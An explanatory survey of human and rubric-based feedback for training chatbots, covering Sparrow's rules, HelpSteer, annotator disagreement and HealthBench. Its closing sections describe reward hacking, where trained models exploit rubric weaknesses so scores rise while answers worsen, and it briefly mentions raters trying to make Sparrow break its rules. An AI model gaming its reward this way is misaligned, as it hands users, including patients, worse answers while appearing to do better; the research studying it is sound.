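- "Do not claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs."
- "The agent should not repeat itself unnecessarily."

A rater saw one rule, tried to steer Sparrow into breaking it, and then marked the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to yes or no. They collected 14,576 of these conversations and used most of them to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule.

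In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies, some of which came with evidence from a Google search. These choices trained an ordinary reward model.

All the raters lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree, and 81% were white. They practised on 5 to 10 examples written by the researchers and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each one. For the preference task and for rating finished conversations against the rules, the researchers used data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

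Sparrow combined the two kinds of judgement each time it answered. It drafted eight replies and showed the user the one with the highest score:

score = P × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here P is the estimated probability that a rater would prefer the reply to an average one, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows a particular one of the n rules.

Suppose there are 23 rules and a reply certainly follows 22 of them but has only a 5% chance of following the last. The rules part of its score is 0.05^(1/23), or about 0.88. If raters would prefer this reply to an average one 73% of the time, its total score is 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.64. An average reply that breaks no rule scores 0.5. A popular reply can therefore win even when the rule model gives a 95% probability that it breaks a rule. The formula also gives every rule the same weight, so a threat lowers the score no more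 than needless repetition does. During training, the researchers instead averaged the rule scores, put them on the same scale as the preference scores and added the two, which also weighted all rules equally.

No rater chose these weights. The researchers had recorded the judgements separately, so they could change the weights later without collecting new ratings, which a single overall verdict would not have allowed.

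Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule judged that they had succeeded in 8% of conversations. When the researchers trained a model on preferences alone, raters liked its replies more, but it broke more rules.

Sparrow did no better than simpler versions on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. They had collected less data on these rules out of concern for raters' well-being, and web searches could turn up support for a bad answer. Also, many of the raters who judged preferences had never done the rule task and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke the rules.

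### Whether narrower questions removed value judgements

To test whether specific rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against every rule. The raters also judged whether Sparrow had said anything harmful in general. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on the general question. The margins of error did not overlap, so the narrower questions produced more agreement. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a model trained on the specific judgements ranked them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only on whether each conversation was safe or unsafe.

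An alpha of 0.53 still leaves a lot of disagreement, and agreement was low on subtle rules such as the one against microaggressions (slight expressions of bias). The researchers themselves had trouble with some conversations. In one, they argued about what Sparrow's reply implied, even though the rule was short. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend and then said they wanted someone like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that the user was looking for a man and that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it hadn't, and the first researcher agreed. Another then noticed that Sparrow hadn't made clear that it had no gender.

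Other value judgements moved from the raters to the people who wrote the rules. When the researchers asked raters to provoke any kind of harm, few tried to get financial advice, although the instructions listed it as an example. Raters regularly tried to get it only when DeepMind set a task about it. The company had drafted its rule against financial advice with an in-house lawyer. DeepMind had therefore already decided that a chatbot should not give such advice, and the rater decided only whether a particular sentence counted as advice. The rule against endorsing conspiracy theories drew on Wikipedia's page about them, and the rule against claiming feelings drew on research into the risk that users will rely too much on a machine that seems human. These choices are defensible, but a user who wants a companion might reject the last one.

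A fixed list also limits what raters can report. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at harm in general revealed problems that none of the specific harm rules covered. Some harms also can't be seen in any single conversation. Sparrow could follow the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when users asked about notable scientists. In a test of ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right answer was "I don't know", reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 87% to 65%, and the wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes.

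Written rules have the advantage that outsiders can read them and object, which they cannot do with the private ideas of harm that Anthropic's raters brought to their work. Glaese and colleagues say users and affected groups should help write future rules. They also acknowledge that their method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones.

### Three models of a rater's role

Anthropic and DeepMind disagreed about how to question raters, but neither stated why a rater's answer should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

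Suppose a rater has to judge whether a joke is offensive. Under extension, the rater applies the designers' judgement to a case they have no time to consider, and says whether the company would find the joke offensive. Under evidence, the rater reports on something that doesn't depend on the designers, either a fact or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would take offence. Under authority, the rater represents the people entitled to decide, and helps to settle whether the model should tell such jokes at all. The designers then have a reason to comply even if they think the answer is wrong.

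These roles call for different recruits and different ways of handling disagreement:

| Role of the rater | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | As error, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that somebody is wrong; a majority verdict is usually enough |
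| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the finding; keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because its researchers said they were training the model on their own preferences and screened raters for agreement with them. He places both Anthropic's programme and DeepMind's Sparrow under evidence. Anthropic chose people for the quality of their conversations, let them interpret the key words and appealed to the "wisdom of the crowd". DeepMind asked raters whether a reply had broken a rule, and Coyne thinks that question has an objective answer.

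Anthropic's placement depends on whether its raters were giving evidence about the public's view of harm or about harm itself. They were a poor sample of the public, since most were US workers from a single job site and 113 of the 143 who answered the survey were white. Skill in conversation is also a weak qualification for judging harm itself. The meaning of the 63% figure depends on the raters' role too. If they were supposed to extend the researchers' judgement, it shows that they often failed. If they were supposed to report what the public thinks, it shows only that the researchers were not typical of their raters. Coyne adds that the Slack discussions mixed the researchers' opinions into evidence that was supposed to be independent.

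Sparrow fits Coyne's categories less neatly than Coyne suggests. DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, taught raters the correct answers and excluded people who failed their checks. Coyne treats this kind of control as typical of extension. Sparrow is easier to understand as a mixture, because the designers chose the standard and the raters reported whether a reply met it. Coyne allows for such mixtures when the designers want raters to track some outside fact.

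Neither programme gave raters authority. Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the company accepts their decisions as binding. His examples of authority include jury learning, a method that predicts how each rater would judge and lets a developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. But making that choice leaves the developer with much of the power.

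If the guidelines do not make the raters' role clear, one rater may try to guess the company's policy while another gives a personal opinion. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement in many rating programmes. He also warns that a company can appear to share responsibility with its raters while still steering their answers.

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role according to the kind of question. A company may use raters as an extension of its own judgement when deciding its chatbot's tone, since nobody else has much claim to a say. Whether a medicine's dose is right calls for evidence from people who know, and whether it is offensive to repeat a song's lyrics calls for evidence about community standards. For political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, he favours giving raters authority.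 Coyne accepts that who won is a factual question, but thinks the decision to answer or refuse needs democratic input. This is the least convincing of his examples, because a representative panel could vote to withhold a well-established fact.

### From raters to written principles

By the end of 2022, Anthropic had begun to replace its raters with AI feedback when training models to be harmless. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers still used human comparisons to train models to be helpful. They also trained models on human judgements of harmlessness, for comparison.

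In this method, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to pick the better answer in each pair. Its choices replace those of human raters, which spares people from reading some harmful text. Coyne reports that in early studies, AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on standard tests, or better.

As with Sparrow, the people who write the principles make many of the value judgements, but now no rater decides whether an answer complies. In Coyne's terms, the choice of principles extends the designers' judgement, while the model's reading of them is a kind of evidence drawn from its training text. That evidence may reflect moral reasoning, community standards or a mixture, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers can survey raters about their backgrounds and measure how far they disagree, but they have no such way to find out whose idea of harm a model has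 picked up from its training text.

Coyne also describes Collective Constitutional AI, a variation in which an outside group, chosen for example because it is representative, selects the principles. The model then extends that group's judgement instead of the company's. This partly provides the wider participation that Glaese and colleagues wanted, but the group still doesn't control how the model applies the principles to a particular answer.

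## NVIDIA's HelpSteer and rating by separate qualities

NVIDIA divided helpfulness into separate qualities, much as DeepMind divided harm into separate rules. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *HelpSteer* that a preference alone doesn't show why one answer is better, so a model trained on preferences may learn to write long answers simply because raters often pick them. They therefore had raters score each answer on five scales. NVIDIA released two more datasets, HelpSteer2 in 2024 and HelpSteer3 in 2025, and published figures on agreement between raters for both.

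### Five scales

Raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. Helpfulness stood for overall quality, and the guidelines described each score:

- 4: "extremely helpful and completely aligned with the spirit" of the request
- 3: "mostly helpful", with "still some room for improvement"
- 2: "partially helpful but misses the overall goal" in some way
- 1: "borderline unhelpful", though "still usable and helpful in a small way"
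- 0: "not useful or helpful at all"

Correctness covered omissions as well as false statements, and coherence covered clarity, consistency and repetition. The other two scales described an answer without grading it. Complexity ranged from language a child could follow to the language of a lawyer or doctor, and verbosity ranged from the shortest possible answer to a long-winded one. Raters judged verbosity against what the user had asked for, so two answers of equal length could get different scores.

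In one of the worked examples for raters, a user asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. An answer that just copies the opening sentence gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. In an example from HelpSteer2, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, but "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets only 3, presumably because it is wordier than the user wanted. In another example, an answer that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul gets 1 for helpfulness.

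With separate scores, developers can decide later how much each quality should count. To train language models on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had a reward model predict the scores and combined three of them:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

By this formula, the plain "No" (4, 4, 4) scores 7.6 and the full sentence (3, 4, 4) scores 6.95. The researchers picked the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. As with Sparrow, the raters did not help choose the weights.

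Developers can also train a language model to write responses that match requested scores, as Wang and colleagues did in 2023. When asked what gravity is, their model described a force that pulls everything together at a low complexity setting, and included the curvature of spacetime at a high one. Other researchers have reused the scales for similar purposes. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) treats different mixtures of the five HelpSteer2 qualities as different targets for a model. *ORBIT* (2026) steers models towards helpful, coherent and concise answers, but uses only HelpSteer's questions, not its raters' scores.

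The five qualities were not very separate in practice. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.85 in the first dataset, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.94 in HelpSteer2. Stronger models had written the HelpSteer2 answers, almost all of which were coherent, so how helpful an answer seemed depended largely on whether it was correct. Raters may also have let their score for one quality influence their score for the next.

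### Adding comparisons and reasons

The HelpSteer2 raters also compared the two answers to each prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons, with the raters' written reasons, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters had to choose the better answer even when the difference was slight, because the researchers wanted to prevent noncommittal ratings. The only exception was an option to mark both answers as invalid, meant for pairs so bad that choosing between them was pointless.

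The comparisons mostly matched the scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the gap in helpfulness. But they also recorded differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to show. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, as happened with the JavaScript task.

Whether this extra detail improves a reward model depends on how developers use it. A reward model trained only on which answer won was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.0% for one trained on helpfulness scores. The researchers then multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

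loss = −m × ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

This raised accuracy to 92.7%, or to 93.7% when training started from the model trained on helpfulness scores. The differences are small, but they suggest that choosing between scores and comparisons matters less than using everything the raters recorded.

A model trained on all five scales reached 92.4%, slightly less than the one trained on helpfulness alone, so the other four scales did not improve accuracy on this test. They had seemed more useful in 2023, when leaving out any one of the five scales made the finished language model score lower on a test of helpfulness. Leaving out correctness lowered the score most.

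The written reasons did not help as training data. A model trained to write a reason before choosing an answer was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for one trained to give only the choice. Wang and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and that raters wrote in free form. The reasons still help people inspect the data. Only the reasons showed that one rater of the JavaScript task had misread the code.

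### From recruits to a finished dataset

The first HelpSteer dataset had only one rater per answer, so NVIDIA could not measure how far its raters agreed. For HelpSteer2 it kept most of the original screening and added more raters and more filters:

1. Candidates did trial assignments, including a check of their English, and took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers.
2. Three raters scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more raters scored it.
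3. Of the scores for each answer, only the three closest together stayed in the dataset.
4. Scale AI, the vendor, reviewed the judgements and removed the work of raters it considered unreliable.
5. The researchers dropped a prompt and both its answers if the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the items.

During collection, NVIDIA and Scale AI also clarified the guidelines, for instance on whether coherence takes in earlier turns of a conversation. Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, at three stages:

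| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines, review and removal of outlying scores | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping items with large disagreement | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The biggest gains came in the middle stage, which combined clearer guidelines with keeping only the three closest scores. Clearer guidelines can change how raters judge, but dropping the outlying scores raises agreement even if nobody judges any better. If five raters score an answer 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 for helpfulness, it enters the dataset with an average of 3.7, although the average of all five scores is 2.4. The two raters who gave low scores might have been careless or might have spotted an error. The published figures don't separate the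 effects of the two changes.

The last filter used only helpfulness scores, so it did little to improve agreement on complexity or verbosity. Coherence had the lowest agreement at first and nearly the lowest at the end, probably partly because kappa tends to be low when most items get similar scores. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4.

For the comparisons, kappa was 0.489 before filtering. Removing outlying judgements and tasks above the two-point limit raised it to 0.843. The researchers then left out the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, and kappa reached 0.878.

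Together, these filters mean that the reward model trains only on pairs where all the remaining raters chose the same answer. Raters could not choose zero, so three judgements that fall on both sides must differ by more than two points unless each is −1 or 1. One filter removes the pairs with the wider spread. The other removes the rest, because their average is a third of a point above or below zero, which rounds to zero.

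### What filtering gains and what it removes

Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 did much better than those trained on older data. Starting from the same language model, Wang and colleagues reached 88.8% on RewardBench with about 10,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, 73.9% with Anthropic's far larger and mostly unfiltered dataset, and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer. Guessing would give 50%. This counts against Anthropic's hope that a large, varied dataset could do as well as a smaller, carefully checked one. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because stronger models wrote the HelpSteer2 answers and the prompts differed.

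However, filtering exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose 70% of raters prefer blunt answers to diplomatic ones, 30% prefer the reverse, and three raters judge each of many pairs containing one answer of each kind. All three choose the blunt answer in 0.7³, or 34.3%, of pairs and the diplomatic one in 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the filter keeps only unanimous pairs, the blunt answer wins 93% of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this triples the reward gap between the two kinds of answer, from 0.85 to 2.54, so a reward model trained on the filtered pairs would predict near-unanimous agreement on a matter of taste.

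Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding of the task. They chose the two-point limit to balance keeping data against reducing noise, although researchers dispute whether such disagreement is noise or information. Gooding and Mansoor's experiment with summaries is also evidence against keeping only the pairs on which raters agree most. NVIDIA's unanimous pairs are more varied than those, ranging from slight to strong preferences.

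Filtering also can't add views that were missing from the start. All the raters for the first two datasets lived in the United States, and Wang and colleagues warned that people elsewhere might have different ideas of what is helpful.

### HelpSteer3's specialists

For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA recruited more widely and matched raters to subjects. Scale AI supplied raters for general questions (46% of the pairs), code (22%) and STEM (12%), and the company Translated supplied raters for the multilingual part (20%). STEM raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed work experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language they judged.

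The multilingual part covers 13 languages, with Chinese making up 30% and Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each. It includes neither Hindi nor Arabic, even though many of the code raters came from India and Egypt. Multilingual raters marked down answers in the wrong language. Code raters also considered whether a program had enough comments and followed the usual style.

After filtering, agreement between raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.857 for the multilingual part to 0.897 for code. Average verdicts from Scale AI's raters clustered around "better", while those from Translated's raters clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two vendors trained their raters differently, perhaps unintentionally, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced answers of more equal quality. Because these reward models gave more weight to stronger preferences,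 such a difference between vendors could affect the result.

The researchers tested the reward models on two sets of right and wrong answers, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. A model trained on the multilingual part picked the right answer 82.4% of the time on RM-Bench, and one trained on the three English-language parts scored 73.7% on JudgeBench. The best published reward models had scored 70.1% and 64.3%, respectively. But training the same starting model on the HelpSteer2 comparisons produced scores of 77.3% and 68.6%, so only about half of the improvement came from the new data.

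The reward model trained on the English-language data was still biased toward longer answers, the problem that had led NVIDIA to create HelpSteer. When both answers were short, it ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

The code results show that raters can agree closely without producing a reward model that reliably picks correct code. Code raters had the highest kappa of any group, yet a reward model trained only on their judgements was right on 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding questions, barely better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to JudgeBench scoring only whether a program works, while their raters also weighed comments and style. If so, the raters were following guidelines that covered more than correctness.

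Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model, Llama 3.3. Its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and to 69.8 with the multilingual one. A language model graded the test, so part of the gain could come from both the grader and the English reward model scoring longer answers higher.

### Whether the item, the format or the rater causes disagreement

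Dropping the items on which raters disagree makes most sense if those items are inherently hard to judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested that assumption in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper for the CoMeDi workshop on disagreement in language data. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with two possible replies, and had 33 computer science students judge them in two formats. In one, the students scored single replies from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked the better reply, or neither, and marked whether the difference was small or large. Two students judged each conversation, and each did so in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

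Overall agreement was about the same in both formats. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the graded preferences. On the simpler question of which reply was better, it was 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from the scores and 0.40 when students chose directly. NVIDIA's unfiltered figures are similarly close, at 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.489 for comparisons. Both results are evidence against the common claim that people compare answers more reliably than they score them.

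However, a student's scores and direct choices matched in only 60% of cases and favored opposite replies in 12%. In the rest, the student had a preference in one format but not the other.

The conversations that students disagreed about also differed between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students were at least three points apart, which was true of about 10% of the single scores and 13% of the preferences. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements in the two formats was 0.2.

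Filtering out the ambiguous items raised kappa to at least 0.70 within each format, but the match between the two formats rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Pooling the judgements from both formats left agreement on the ambiguous items no better than chance.

The researchers then had eight small language models judge the same replies. In their main method, a model "preferred" the reply to which it gave the higher probability. Pairs of models agreed closely, mostly with a kappa above 0.8, but models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The items that models disagreed on were also almost entirely different from those that the students disagreed on, with an overlap below 0.07. Part of the agreement between models is to be expected, because several pairs were a model and its own further-trained version. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the result may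 not hold for the much larger models that developers use as graders.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends mainly on the task format and on who is judging, and that very few items are ambiguous in every setting. The largest difference was between people and models, followed by the difference between formats. This ranking comes from separate comparisons, and the study did not calculate what share of the disagreement each factor explained.

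The evidence on format also has weaknesses. No student did the same task twice, so ordinary inconsistency could account for some of the changed verdicts. Only two students judged each conversation, so whether it counted as ambiguous depended heavily on which two they were. Repeating the same format with new students might have produced a rather different set of ambiguous conversations.

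## HealthBench and experts who write the scoring criteria

NVIDIA's raters used the same five scales for every answer, whether the user had asked for a poem or a summary. In medicine, general scales like these leave raters to decide for themselves most of what makes an answer good, because a good reply about a baby's fever has little in common with a good reply about a drug interaction. Some developers therefore ask experts to write a separate rubric once for each question, and a model grader then uses it to score any number of answers.

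*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the move from overall scores to rubrics, describes how rubrics also provide training rewards for tasks that can't be checked automatically. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is a large public example of expert-written rubrics.

### What the physicians wrote

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench's 5,000 conversations were partly generated automatically and partly written by people trying to make models fail, and that OpenAI selected them for difficulty. Each conversation ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a clinician, and the model being tested writes the reply.

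Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduced a similar test in Chinese, the HealthBench rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. They cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and instruction following.

OpenAI had physicians judge whether model answers met 34 "consensus" criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. It also released a version of the test limited to its most thoroughly validated criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Most of the other criteria apply to only one conversation, and OpenAI's data on agreement between physicians do not cover them.

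### From points to a score

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. A physician might write these criteria:

- +10: tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby urgently
- +5: explains why fever is more dangerous at this age
- +5: lists other warning signs, such as poor feeding
- −8: recommends ibuprofen

One answer sends the parent to a doctor and explains the danger, but also recommends ibuprofen and lists no warning signs. It earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. The best possible answer earns 20, so the score is 7/20, or 0.35. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the general formula:

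score = (points of all criteria met, including penalties) / (sum of the positive points)

A result below zero counts as zero.

A second answer explains the danger, lists the warning signs and doesn't mention ibuprofen, but never tells the parent to see a doctor. It scores 10/20, or 0.5, and beats the first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that an answer that misses a critical criterion can win back the lost points by meeting easier ones.

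Other formulas treat faults differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each fault an answer avoids and divides by the total of all the points, ignoring minus signs. The two answers about the baby would then score 15/28 (0.54) and 18/28 (0.64), and a blank reply would score 8/28 (0.29) because it avoids every fault. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion but only 1 for failing a formatting criterion. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria. All these designers had to decide how far minor good points may offset a dangerous fault.

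### How often physicians agreed that a criterion was met

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements released by OpenAI, in which 186 physicians marked whether model answers met the 34 consensus criteria. Usually two physicians checked each answer against a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of these cases.

The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but 77% of all verdicts were "met", and two physicians who each said "met" that often at random would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, who ranked answers, reached about 0.46. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but medical training and a written criterion didn't make agreement unusually high.

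OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as its model grader and found that it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%. OpenAI also measured the grader with macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label, then weights "met" and "not met" equally. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the verdicts but have a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.71, while physicians compared with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the medical theme. On these criteria, the grader is a fair substitute for one more physician, though this is a modest standard because the physicians disagreed so often.

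Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the disagreement but mostly failed to find them. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusually harsh or lenient physicians lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points, so the common practice of dismissing outlying raters would barely have reduced disagreement here. The choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular combination of conversation, answer and criterion.

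Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked needed information or had ambiguous wording, but on only 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain. Where neither problem arose, they disagreed on 13.2%. Test writers might therefore reduce disagreement by making the conversations clearer, though this difference accounts for only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from physicians who would have given a different verdict on another day.

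### Physicians' own answers

OpenAI also scored answers that physicians wrote. In the first round, which used models from September 2024, physicians improved the models' answers by editing them, while physicians who wrote without a model's help scored lowest. By April 2025, The Decoder reports, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers.

This may be partly because of how doctors write. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in a chat window. Clinicians' reference answers in *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A rubric with eleven criteria favours answers that mention the most, so a physician may score low for leaving out something vital or just for being as brief as usual.

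OpenAI's next version, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026 and corrects for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as a set of 525 conversations between clinicians and models, again with a physician-written rubric for each. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models. The physicians who wrote comparison answers had unlimited time and internet access.

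The physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched alongside the test. Most of its lead over the physicians appeared only when it ran inside the product. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, though the data are public and others can repeat the work.

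### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubric scores as training rewards at Scale AI. Their formula is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about pitfalls have a weight of 0.9 and are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so meeting them raises the reward.

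Language models wrote most of these rubrics, usually working from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends about 150 in the first four hours, to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that meets everything except the recommended dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The dose of about 150 is one author's clinical judgement, but an essential criterion requires it, so a grader following the rubric would mark down any other first dose, however well the answer defended it.

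Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them using a rubric written for that prompt. A comparison model learned from overall scores of 1 to 10 that the same grader gave without a rubric. Training with rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% over the comparison model, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The gain was much smaller over a baseline in which the grader could see a reference answer. A single generic list, with criteria such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

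Showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10 gave the best results overall, better than adding up the criteria. Part of a rubric's value may therefore come from reminding the grader what to look for, rather than from the separate verdicts. But with a single score, an outsider can't see how the grader weighted the criteria or which one lowered an answer's score.

HealthBench allowed a direct comparison of physicians' rubrics with rubrics written by models. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

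| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, but no rubric | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues treat the last two results as comparable. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, because physicians from the same project wrote the test's criteria. They did no better, which suggests that a model can do much of the drafting. Expertise still seems to matter, since rubrics written without a reference answer did worse. Experts may be able to contribute by writing or approving one good answer instead of a dozen criteria.

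The weights made surprisingly little difference in another experiment on HealthBench. Dropping the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and dropping the pitfalls left it unchanged. The researchers suspect that models write poor pitfall criteria because foreseeing likely mistakes takes experience. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) found a much larger effect. Its researchers had a language model compare criteria in pairs to decide which mattered more. Training with the resulting weights raised a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general chatbot test, by 41% over its starting point, compared with 14% when every criterion counted equally. The researchers warn that in fields such as healthcare, the language model may not know enough to set the weights and might need experts' comparisons.

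### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's reward, including exploiting weaknesses in the rubric. After a certain point, the score may keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI and two universities studied this problem in *Chasing the Tail*.

They argue that a rubric's mistakes about which answers are best do the most damage. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting version. If β is 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 0.9 is 148 times the factor for one with 0.4. Training therefore makes a mediocre answer common if the rubric gives it a top score, while confusing two poor answers matters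 little because both become rare.

Ordinary rubrics are weakest at comparing strong answers, because two good answers can meet every criterion and tie. Zhang and colleagues found that rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better answer 66% of the time when both answers were weak, but only 40% of the time when both were strong, counting ties as errors.

To improve the rubrics, the researchers gave a language model two of the highest-scoring answers and asked it to add or sharpen criteria that told them apart. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion that the reply should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did. After several rounds of this with answers from a range of strong models, the rubrics picked the better strong answer 48% of the time. That is still low, but the improvement had a large effect on training.

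With the initial medical rubrics, the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent peaked after about 60 training steps and then fell quickly, while its reward kept rising. With the refined rubrics, the decline began only after about 160 steps. Refining the rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rate, so the reward and the win rate may share some of its biases.

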